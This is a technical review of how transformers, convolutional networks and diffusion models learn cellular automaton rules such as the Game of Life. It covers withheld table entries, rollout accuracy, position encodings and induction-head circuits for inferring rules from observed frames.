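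All 13 failures in the longer runs involved entries 0 (000) and 7 (111). These are the only neighbourhoods that can occur at two adjacent cells, as 111 does in 1111. If the entry's output is v, those two cells become vv at the next step, and whether the sum of a window containing both is odd or even doesn't depend on v. Some visible cells therefore carry no information about v, which may explain why these entries were harder.

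Gray reports that for two of the eight entries, some runs settled on a different rule that also fitted the visible cells. This can happen because the network passes unrounded numbers from one step to the next. It could output 0.3 for a withheld cell that should be 1, then treat 0.3 as a live cell at the next step. All later visible cells would be correct, but the withheld cell would round to 0.

### What the wider rule and the convolution add

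Rule D has a neighbourhood of five cells. If L₂, L₁, C, R₁ and R₂ are their states from left to right, the next state is

L₁ XOR ((C OR R₁) AND (L₂ OR R₂)).

The proof about similarity does not apply to this rule, so the comparison between training methods is more useful evidence. Networks trained on single steps predicted the withheld entries with accuracy close to the 62.5 percent that Gray expected from the balance of outcomes alone. Feeding rounded predictions into the next step helped little, but training with unrounded predictions, which let gradients flow back through all four steps, succeeded in every run.

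Unrounded predictions help but are not essential. Gray also withheld entries of Rule 30 and passed forward only rounded predictions. A vote among the three most similar neighbourhoods gives the wrong answer for six of the entries, but the transformer still recovered them in 10 of 60 runs.

The number of visible entries also mattered. With 14 of Rule D's 32 entries withheld, all ten runs succeeded, but with 16 withheld, none did. For another five-cell rule, all ten runs succeeded with 24 entries withheld. The share of a table that can be missing therefore varies between rules, depending on how the visible entries constrain the others.

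A one-dimensional convolutional network reached 100 percent, a ceiling against which Gray compares the transformer's 96.7 percent on Rule D. The convolutional network has an advantage because a convolution whose window matches the neighbourhood gives a withheld neighbourhood the same output wherever it appears. Training on any visible error caused by that output therefore corrects it at every position. The transformer first has to learn which cells determine the output and that the same rule applies at every position.

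### What the circuit analysis establishes

Gray examined two transformers that had recovered a withheld entry of Rule 150 perfectly. For each, he expressed the output as a polynomial in the three cells. The odd-or-even rule has the polynomial

L + C + R − 2LC − 2LR − 2CR + 4LCR.

In the fitted polynomials, the coefficients of the terms that multiply cells together ranged from −25.3 to 46.1, so the output was far from a weighted sum. Gray also emphasises that the fit had no error, but this would be true for any function of three cells, because the polynomial has eight coefficients and there are only eight neighbourhoods.

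Linear probes suggest that the first layer gathers information about the neighbours and the second computes the rule. After the first layer, a probe recovered the left neighbour's state 75 percent of the time but the correct outcome only 57 percent of the time, close to chance. After the second layer, it recovered the outcome 98 percent of the time. One unit in the second layer was on when the outcome was 1 and off when it was 0, whereas a template would respond to only one neighbourhood.

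Gray limits the conclusion to the function that the networks compute. Different circuits can compute the same function, and the analysis does not single out one circuit. Gray even uses template matching, with one unit for each of the eight neighbourhoods, to prove that a single transformer layer can compute any three-cell rule.

No one appears to have published a reply to Gray or an independent replication. *Spatial Induction Heads* and a paper by Guo and Liu, which both appeared later in 2026, also deal with missing neighbourhoods, but neither discusses Gray's work.

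### Neighbourhoods that disappear as the automaton runs

Neighbourhoods can be missing from the training data even when nobody withholds them. In *Learning Cellular Automaton Dynamics with Neural Networks* (1992), Wulff and Hertz trained networks on the histories of nine chaotic elementary automata. Each history came from a ring of 60 cells and covered 1,000 steps, starting 100 steps after a random initial row. By then, some neighbourhoods may no longer occur.

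Under Rule 126, for example, the neighbourhood 010 can occur only in the initial row, so later rows contain no information about its outcome. The rule sets a cell to 0 if all three cells in its neighbourhood are equal, and to 1 otherwise. To produce 010, the left and right cells must both become 0, so the neighbourhood around each must consist of equal cells. These two neighbourhoods overlap, so all five cells involved are equal, and the middle cell becomes 0 instead of 1.

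Wulff and Hertz distinguished three levels of success. A network could continue the history it had trained on, predict the automaton's later behaviour from any start, or learn the complete rule, which they tested by checking every possible neighbourhood. When all cells shared the same weights, as in a convolution, the networks learned the later behaviour of all nine automata from at most ten steps of history, but learned the complete rule for only four. Wulff and Hertz concluded that the histories of these four contain every neighbourhood.

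Without shared weights, each cell had to learn from its own history. The networks could still continue all nine histories, but they learned the general later behaviour of only one automaton and did not learn the complete rule for any of them.

With shared weights, the network easily learned the Game of Life rule for all 512 patches from 200 steps on a 60×60 board. Wulff and Hertz attribute this to the variety of patches in the history and to the choice of network. The network had no hidden layer, but it could multiply pairs of cells before summing. That takes 1 + 9 + 36 = 46 weights, far fewer than the 512 entries in the rule table. These are enough for the Game of Life because the hand-built solution with one squared unit, (2n + c − 6)², contains no products of more than two cells. For the elementary automata, the network also multiplied all three cells, which gave it eight weights for eight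 entries. It could therefore represent every table, so its structure did not help it predict neighbourhoods missing from the training data.

The network's success also depended on when the data were recorded. Wulff and Hertz used boards on which patterns were still developing. Random boards often settle into small, separate patterns, such as blocks (2×2 squares of live cells) and blinkers (lines of three that alternate between horizontal and vertical). A board with only widely spaced blocks and blinkers contains 31 of the 512 patches and seven of the 18 situations.

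No cell on such a board has more than three live neighbours, whereas 36 percent of cells do on a random board with a density of 0.38. Springer and Kenyon's hand-built network would predict every such settled board correctly even without its unit for overcrowding. These boards are therefore poor data for both training and testing. Random boards include the missing neighbourhoods, and a board designed by hand, like Bibin and Dereventsov's, can too.

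Even neighbourhoods that do occur may be too rare for reliable training. One of Guo and Liu's convolutional networks was meant to learn a detector for each of the 18 situations. In every run that was not perfectly accurate, the first errors were mostly in one of the two rarest situations, each about 0.2 percent of cells, and the network had formed no detector for it. Longer training, wider layers or larger batches did not fix the problem. The three runs in the main experiment still completed 99.7 percent of test sequences on average, so a missing detector barely lowered the overall score.

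## Transformers, and models that must infer the rule from observed frames

A convolution has the automaton's neighbourhood built in, but a transformer has to learn which cells matter as well as how they determine the next state. Researchers have trained transformers on just the Game of Life, and also on large families of rules, where the network has to infer the current rule from a few observed frames.

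### Attention as a learned neighbourhood

A transformer represents every cell by a token, which is a list of numbers. An attention layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The layer's output for token i is a weighted average of all the values:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ).

The weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. Token i takes most from the tokens whose keys match its query best.

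A 16×16 board has 256 tokens, one per cell, so the attention weights form a 256×256 table. Attention acts as a 3×3 window if each row of this table has 1/9 at the nine cells of the patch and almost 0 at the other 247. The weighted average is then the number of live cells in the patch divided by nine. A transformer adds this result to the token's original numbers, so the cell's own state is still available, and subtracting it from the patch total gives the number of live neighbours. The remaining layers only have to map each of the 18 combinations of cell state and live-neighbour count to live or dead.

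The formula does not include the layout of the board. If the tokens contained only the cells' states, all dead cells would have the same query and receive the same average. Designers therefore add information about each cell's position, and the model has to learn from it which cells are neighbours.

### A transformer with one attention layer

In 2025 the blog sidsite.com presented a transformer that learned the Game of Life with a single attention layer. In a Hacker News discussion, copied on frontpage, the blogger explained that the learned attention weights came close to a 3×3 average. Linear probes also recovered each cell's previous state and its number of live neighbours from the tokens after the attention layer. Unlike a unit in a convolutional network, a token starts with no information about its neighbours, so the probes show that attention collected this information.

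Training made little progress for a long time and then succeeded abruptly. It was very sensitive to the random initial weights and the training settings, and the largest board it worked on was 16×16. The author guesses that the attention pattern is hard to find, but that the rest follows quickly once parts of it are in place. Because the model learned a separate position code for each cell, it cannot run on a larger board, unlike a convolution.

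The author considered training complete when the model had predicted 1,024 training batches perfectly and had run 100 games for 100 steps without an error. Several commenters found this test too weak, and one, Gwern, asked for a check of all 512 patches. The author extended the test to 10,000 games of 100 steps, again without an error. Statistically, that limits the share of such games that contain an error to about 3 in 10,000, compared with 3 in 100 for the original test.

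The author also trained a version whose attention weights were set by hand to the exact 3×3 pattern, and it got all 512 patches right. This proves that this version learned the rule, because each token receives information only from its own patch. The author pointed out that the same check isn't a proof for learned attention, because the weights can depend on a cell's position and on the states of all the other cells.

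Even a small leak of weight to distant cells can cause errors. If each of the 247 distant cells gets 0.2 percent of the weight that a neighbour gets, and all of them are alive, together they add about half a live neighbour (247 × 0.002 = 0.49), which puts the count midway between two whole numbers. The model could then handle a patch correctly on an otherwise empty board and wrongly on a crowded one. Ruling this out by testing would take all 2²⁵⁶ boards, about 10⁷⁷. The exhaustive test that settles the matter for a one-step convolutional network is therefore infeasible for this transformer, even though it learned the same rule.

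### LifeGPT

A year earlier, *LifeGPT* (Berkovich and Buehler, 2024) had trained a larger transformer, with 12 layers and eight attention heads per layer. It worked like a language model. Each training text contained a random 32×32 board, written row by row as 1,024 characters, followed by the next board. The board's opposite edges were joined, but the model had to learn this and the board's width from 10,000 examples.

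The training loss levelled off between 0.2 and 0.4, but it is a poor measure of how well the model had learned the rule because it also covered the random starting board, which no model can predict. Even a perfect model would have a loss of about 0.25 on these texts. Berkovich and Buehler therefore judged the model by the share of cells it predicted correctly.

One model was trained on boards with a density of 0.5, and a second on boards with densities spread evenly from 0 to 1. The first model got more than 99.5 percent of cells right on boards with a density of 0.4 or higher, but its accuracy fell below 80 percent in places between 0.1 and 0.3. At a density of 0.2, a model that always answers "dead" gets 79 percent. The second model got every cell right on nearly every test board. However, only the second model's training randomly hid 15 percent of the preceding characters, so the boards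 may not account for the whole improvement.

Berkovich and Buehler suggest that the model trained at 0.5 had too few examples of births, because a birth needs exactly three live neighbours. But births make up 11 percent of cells at that density, which is more than a million examples in 10,000 boards. Attention to distant cells might explain the pattern better. A 32×32 board with a density of 0.5 nearly always has between 460 and 560 live cells, so this attention would add almost the same amount each time, and the model could learn to correct for it. On a sparser board it would add less, and the model would overcorrect. The error would matter most at densities of 0.2 and 0.3, where many cells are close to a threshold, and less at very high densities, where nearly every cell dies by a wide margin.

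Berkovich and Buehler predicted many steps with a rollout, in which each predicted board becomes the input for the next prediction. They ran the better model for 250 steps from ten boards, five random and five with well-known patterns. Three of the ten rollouts went wrong. The first error was one cell in two of them and two cells in the third, which started from a glider. The errors then spread until the predicted board looked little like the real one.

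All three failures tended to occur on boards that were mostly empty, with a few live cells near an edge. The training boards had evenly spaced densities, so only about 50 of the 10,000 had a density below 0.5 percent. The few live cells on those boards were scattered. The model had therefore seen compact groups of live cells, but hardly ever on an otherwise empty board. This would make no difference to a convolutional network. Berkovich and Buehler conclude that their model approximates the Game of Life extremely well but does not replicate the rule exactly.

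Their follow-up, AutomataGPT, covers many two-dimensional rules. *Spatial Induction Heads* notes that AutomataGPT receives the rule in its prompt when forecasting. The model also does the reverse task of identifying the rule from given boards.

### Rules in the weights and rules in the context

A network trained only on the Game of Life can store the rule in its weights. If the rule changes from one sequence to the next, the network has to infer it from the context, meaning the observed frames it receives as input, and its weights can store only a method for doing so.

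In 2021, Aach and colleagues trained a convolutional network on many randomly generated variants of the Game of Life and found that it could, to some extent, predict the next board under rules absent from training. In 2024, Burtsev trained transformers on one-dimensional automata. The transformers received ten successive rows of 20 cells and had to continue the sequence, also under rules absent from training.

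Guo and Liu made the task two-dimensional and the test much stricter. Their boards have 8×8 cells with opposite edges joined. The rules are the 262,144 that depend only on a cell's own state and its number of live neighbours, so each is a table with 18 rows, one for each situation. Half were available for training and half were held out. The network observes eight frames and has to predict the next eight. There are four levels of difficulty:

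- Level 1 uses only the Game of Life.
- Level 2 uses new sequences from the rules in the training half.
- Level 3 uses the held-out rules.
- Level 4 also hides a table entry that the prediction needs, the case discussed in the previous section.

At levels 2 and 3, Guo and Liu kept only sequences whose observed frames contain every situation needed later, so those frames always determine the right answer. A prediction counts as correct only if all 8 × 64 = 512 cells are right.

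### Why per-cell accuracy misleads

With 512 cells to predict, even a small error rate per cell means that many rollouts contain an error. If each cell has a 99.9 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 512 are right is 0.999⁵¹², or about 60 percent. At 99 percent per cell, it is 0.6 percent. On LifeGPT's larger boards, 99.9 percent accuracy per cell would leave only 36 percent of boards without an error after a single step.

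Guo and Liu retrained several earlier designs on their data and measured them both ways on the held-out rules. The per-cell figures are for one step ahead, with the true frames as input:

| Model | Cells correct | Rollouts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Growing neural cellular automaton, a network applied repeatedly at each cell | 77.1% | 12.6% |
| Burtsev's transformer | 92.7% | 3.9% |
| AutomataGPT | 93.5% | 16.2% |
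| Standard convolutional network | 96.3% | 18.9% |
| LifeGPT | 99.8% | 64.2% |
| Convolutional network with two-frame filters | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The two measures rank the models differently. Burtsev's transformer predicted far more cells correctly than the growing automaton but completed fewer rollouts. It completed 3.9 percent of them, no better than the 4.1 percent that a model achieves by ignoring the evidence about the rule.

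The standard convolutional network's errors must also be concentrated in certain sequences. It completes almost a fifth of rollouts without a mistake, but if its errors were independent, it would complete fewer than one in 100 million. An average doesn't describe every run either. The three LifeGPT runs completed 95, 51 and 47 percent of rollouts, although their per-cell accuracies were all between 99.8 and 99.99 percent.

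A model can also predict most cells correctly from other knowledge, without applying the exact rule to any of them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that an observer with too little computing power to simulate the Game of Life would instead learn its recurring objects and how they move and interact. Requiring complete rollouts to be correct makes it much less likely that such a model will be mistaken for one that has learned the rule.

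### Finding the neighbours in a line of text

A transformer can fail on the Game of Life if it cannot locate a cell's neighbours. Guo and Liu trained a small two-layer transformer that reads each frame row by row as a line of 64 tokens, and they varied only the position encoding. With one-dimensional rotary positions, the model completed 39.1 percent of Game of Life rollouts. With two-dimensional rotary positions and the same number of weights, it completed all of them.

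Language models usually encode position with rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The match between a query at position i and a key at position j then depends only on their contents and the offset j − i. This works well when a given neighbour is always at the same offset.

On a board with joined edges, the distances from a cell to its neighbours in the previous frame depend on the cell's position. For most cells, the left neighbour is 65 places back, 64 for the frame and one for the column. For a cell in the first column, the left neighbour is at the other end of the row, 57 places back. Both distances lead to a neighbour from every cell, but not always the same one. From a cell in the middle of the board, 57 places back is the lower-left neighbour. A transformer that used the nine interior distances for every cell would be right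 in the interior. At the left edge, it would count one wrong cell, the last cell of the row two above instead of the last cell of the row below.

The trained model's mistakes fit this account. The 28 border cells make up 44 percent of the board but had 95 percent of the errors. Guo and Liu say that their explanation concerns what the encoding can express, and that they did not locate the mechanism inside the trained model.

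The two-dimensional position encoding applies separate rotations for rows and columns, so the network can distinguish "one column to the left" from "seven columns to the right". On a wrapping board eight columns wide, the only cell at either offset is the left neighbour, so attending to both offsets finds that neighbour for every cell. This may be why the encoding did not need to match the size of the board. Versions with deliberately wrong periods also completed between 98.4 and 100 percent of rollouts.

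A separate learned code for each position, as in the sidsite model, also worked. All three runs completed every Game of Life rollout, so attention can learn the layout of the board. On unseen rules, two-dimensional positions helped less consistently. They raised the success rate of a four-layer transformer from 82.6 to 99.3 percent, but a two-layer transformer stayed below 18 percent with either scheme.

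### Matching a situation to what followed it

If the rule is known, the network only has to locate a cell's neighbours, because its weights can store the outcome. For an unknown rule, it also needs an example from the observed frames. To predict the next state of a dead cell with two live neighbours, for instance, it has to find an earlier dead cell with two live neighbours, check what that cell became one frame later, and predict the same state.

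The situation and its outcome are in different frames, and most networks did not learn to connect them reliably. These are the averages over three runs for some of the models:

| Model | Weights | Game of Life | Training rules | Unseen rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional network | 116,097 | 100% | 22.6% | 18.9% |
| Convolutional network with two-frame filters | 17,994 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
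| Two-layer transformer | 165,825 | 100% | 28.7% | 25.8% |
| The same, with each cell's previous neighbourhood in its token | 166,529 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Transformer with shifted values | 2,625 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns are close in every row. A network that had stored the training rules would do much better on them than on new ones. So when these networks succeed, they infer the rule from the context, and their failures include familiar rules as well as new ones.

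The standard convolutional network receives the eight frames as eight input channels, and its layers together cover the whole board, so it has access to all the evidence. But its filters have separate weights for each frame. A filter that detects "dead with two live neighbours, then alive" in frames 1 and 2 doesn't detect the same event in frames 2 and 3, so the network would have to learn it separately for each of the seven pairs. Five times as much training raised the success rate only to about 20.6 percent.

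The improved network slides a filter over time as well as space. The filter covers the 3×3 patch in two adjacent frames, and the layers behind it turn each transition into one of 36 codes, one for each pairing of 18 situations with two outcomes. The network adds up the codes over the whole board and all the frames to get a tally, which might show that dead cells with two live neighbours stayed dead 0 times and became alive 23 times. It then looks up each cell's current situation in this tally and predicts the outcome that followed it.

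The comparison between 18.9 and 99.7 percent doesn't isolate the effect of the two-frame filter because, unlike the standard network, this one has the tally built in and starts with the correct values for the weights that add up the codes. It also trained five times as long. Guo and Liu's comparison is better controlled, since every version of their attention model has 144,050 weights. With filters that covered only one frame at a time, the model completed 87.9 percent of rollouts on unseen rules when it used learned positions and 15.6 percent when it didn't. With filters that covered two or three adjacent frames, it completed at least 99.8 percent in every setting.

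The two-frame convolutional network still made a few errors because it lacked detectors for the rare situations described in the previous section. These are probably among the four situations with zero or eight live neighbours, since each occurs at only one in 512 cells on a random board.

The same remedy works for transformers. Adding each cell's neighbourhood from the previous frame to its token gives the token both a situation and its outcome. This raised the two-layer transformer from 25.8 to 99.9 percent with only 704 more weights. The smallest successful model, with 2,625 weights, shifts the attention values by one frame. Its keys describe the situations in one frame, and its values contain the states of the same cells in the next, so a query for the current situation retrieves the outcome. All three runs of this model were exact. But when the training data also contained sequences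 that the observed frames did not determine, and the numerical precision was different, two of three runs completed only 84 and 93 percent.

Making the standard transformer larger was much less effective. Guo and Liu had predicted that its success would rise steadily with width, but it did not:

| Layers | Weights | Unseen rules, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 165,825 | 17.8%, 28.6%, 31.2% |
| 4 | 924,801 | 92.6%, 76.4%, 87.8% |
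| 6 | 2,866,753 | 49.0%, 4.1%, 58.9% |
| 8 | 6,581,505 | 4.1%, 84.7%, 69.2% |

The runs at 4.1 percent never learned to use the evidence. Every run that did learn started within the first 18,000 training steps, and none of the others learned later, even with 200,000 steps. From one random start, the largest model learned to use the evidence in the normal training run but not in the longer one.

### Why these networks have to group the patches

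The successes on unseen rules show that a network treats different arrangements of the same number of live neighbours as equivalent, which perfect accuracy on the Game of Life cannot show. Eight frames of 64 cells contain 7 × 64 = 448 transitions, fewer than the 512 possible patches. If the observed boards were random, about 42 percent of the patches that occurred next would have no exact copy in those transitions. A network that looked up whole patches would therefore fail on many sequences and could not complete 99.9 percent of rollouts under unfamiliar rules.

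The two-frame convolutional network's layers provide one channel for each of the 18 situations, which helps with the grouping. The transformer with neighbourhoods in its tokens has no such channels, so it must have learned the grouping from examples. Its predictions depend on the patches in the right way, but this doesn't mean that one of its units contains the neighbour count.

The right example is hard to find when the situation is rare in the observed frames. Guo and Liu examined a transformer that processed each frame with a separate convolution and had to learn to connect adjacent frames. It completed 88.8 percent of rollouts on unseen rules. In the first predicted frame, its three runs got 7, 11 and 23 percent of cells wrong when the cell's current situation had occurred only once in the observed frames, and none wrong when it had occurred at least 17 times.

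The attention formula explains why. Suppose an exact match scores β and each of the other 447 transitions scores 0. With β = 1, the exact match gets e/(e + 447), or 0.6 percent of the attention, and the others outweigh it. With β = 20, the value that Guo and Liu fixed in one of their exact models, the others together get only about a millionth. However, fixing β at 20 did not improve the transformer that had to learn the connection. Its matching was also imprecise in other ways, since for cells it predicted wrongly, much of the attention went to situations that differed by one live neighbour.

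### Finishing one frame before predicting the next

Guo and Liu also tested diffusion models, which many video generators use. These models start with random noise in all eight future frames and gradually remove it. The standard version completed no rollouts on unseen rules and 24.9 percent of those on the Game of Life. Its predictions were usually right for two or three frames, and then their accuracy dropped sharply.

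The failure came partly from the order of the calculation. A deeper diffusion model completed 42.2 percent of Game of Life rollouts when it worked on all the frames together, and 99.9 percent, with the same weights, when it finished each frame before starting the next. For billiard balls moving at constant speed, the order made almost no difference (99.2 and 100 percent). A ball's position several frames ahead follows directly from its current position and velocity, whereas the Game of Life has to be computed one step at a time.

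Later frames do little to correct earlier ones, because several boards can lead to the same next board. While the earlier frame is still partly noise, the model computes the later one from unreliable input. This model's weights could clearly compute the rule, but judging by its usual output, it would have seemed to have learned the rule badly. A failed rollout is therefore stronger evidence about what a network can do when run in a particular way than about what it contains.

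### One layer to gather and one to match

*Spatial Induction Heads* examines how a transformer can infer a rule without convolutions or two-dimensional positions. It starts from the induction head, a pair of attention layers that researchers first found in language models. If a text contains A followed by B and then A again, an induction head finds the earlier A and predicts B. For a cellular automaton, the head must match a neighbourhood of cells, which in two dimensions are spread out along the token sequence.

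The paper proposes that one layer gathers the neighbourhood and the next finds earlier matches for it. In an elementary automaton, the token for a cell predicts the cell to its right. The first layer collects four cells from the previous row, at positions −1, 0, 1 and 2 relative to the token. The cells at 0, 1 and 2 are the neighbourhood of the predicted cell and form the query. The cells at −1, 0 and 1 are the neighbourhood that produced the token's own state and form its key, so that later tokens can use the token as an example.

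Suppose the next cell in Rule 110 has the neighbourhood 101. The second layer attends to all earlier cells that had the same neighbourhood. These are all in state 1, so their average is 1, which is the right prediction.

The paper proves that a two-layer transformer can do this with position codes that do not grow with the size of the board or the length of the sequence. For fixed rules, the prediction is guaranteed to be correct if the first layer is accurate enough and matching positions score sufficiently higher than others. The required gap in scores grows with the logarithm of the ratio of non-matching to matching positions, so a neighbourhood that has occurred only once needs the sharpest attention. This is consistent with the errors that Guo and Liu's transformer made on rare situations.

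The same circuit can handle rules that involve chance. If a neighbourhood has occurred n times and state y followed it m times, the best prediction gives y a probability of

(m + α) / (n + Vα),

where V is the number of states and α describes how the rules were drawn. With two states, α = 1 and seven live outcomes out of ten, the probability of a live cell is 8/12, or about 67 percent. The trained transformers' probabilities were very close to these values.

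The experiments used elementary automata, three-cell neighbourhoods with three states, and a two-dimensional neighbourhood of a cell and the four cells that share a side with it. In rollouts of fixed rules absent from training, the two-layer transformers predicted at least 99.99 percent of cells correctly. This figure is per cell and doesn't give the share of perfect rollouts, but one error usually spreads to many cells in later frames, so only a small share of the rollouts is likely to have gone wrong.

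Three kinds of evidence support the view that the trained networks work as proposed. Much of the first layer's attention goes to the predicted neighbourhood cells, and much of the second layer's goes to earlier matches. Linear probes can recover the whole neighbourhood at the stage where the first layer should have assembled it, and the prediction after the second layer's attention. The most direct evidence is that blocking attention to the neighbourhood cells or to the earlier matches lowered accuracy, while blocking attention to the same number of randomly chosen cells had little effect.

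The blocking experiment shows that the predictions depend on these cells, which attention maps and probes alone cannot show. But the networks were built to suit the proposed circuit. They had two layers, with a single attention head in the second, and in one version the first layer had one head for each cell to be gathered. A larger transformer with more heads might solve the task differently.

The task was also easier than Guo and Liu's in that it involved 8, 27 or 32 possible neighbourhoods, all of which occurred in the observed frames. Finding an exact copy of a neighbourhood was therefore always enough, and the network never had to learn that some neighbourhoods are equivalent. On the 3×3 patches of the Game of Life family, a two-layer transformer with the same kind of learned positions completed only 25.8 percent of rollouts. The circuit in *Spatial Induction Heads* explains how a transformer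 can find a neighbourhood and look up what followed it, but not how a transformer could learn to count the live cells in a neighbourhood.
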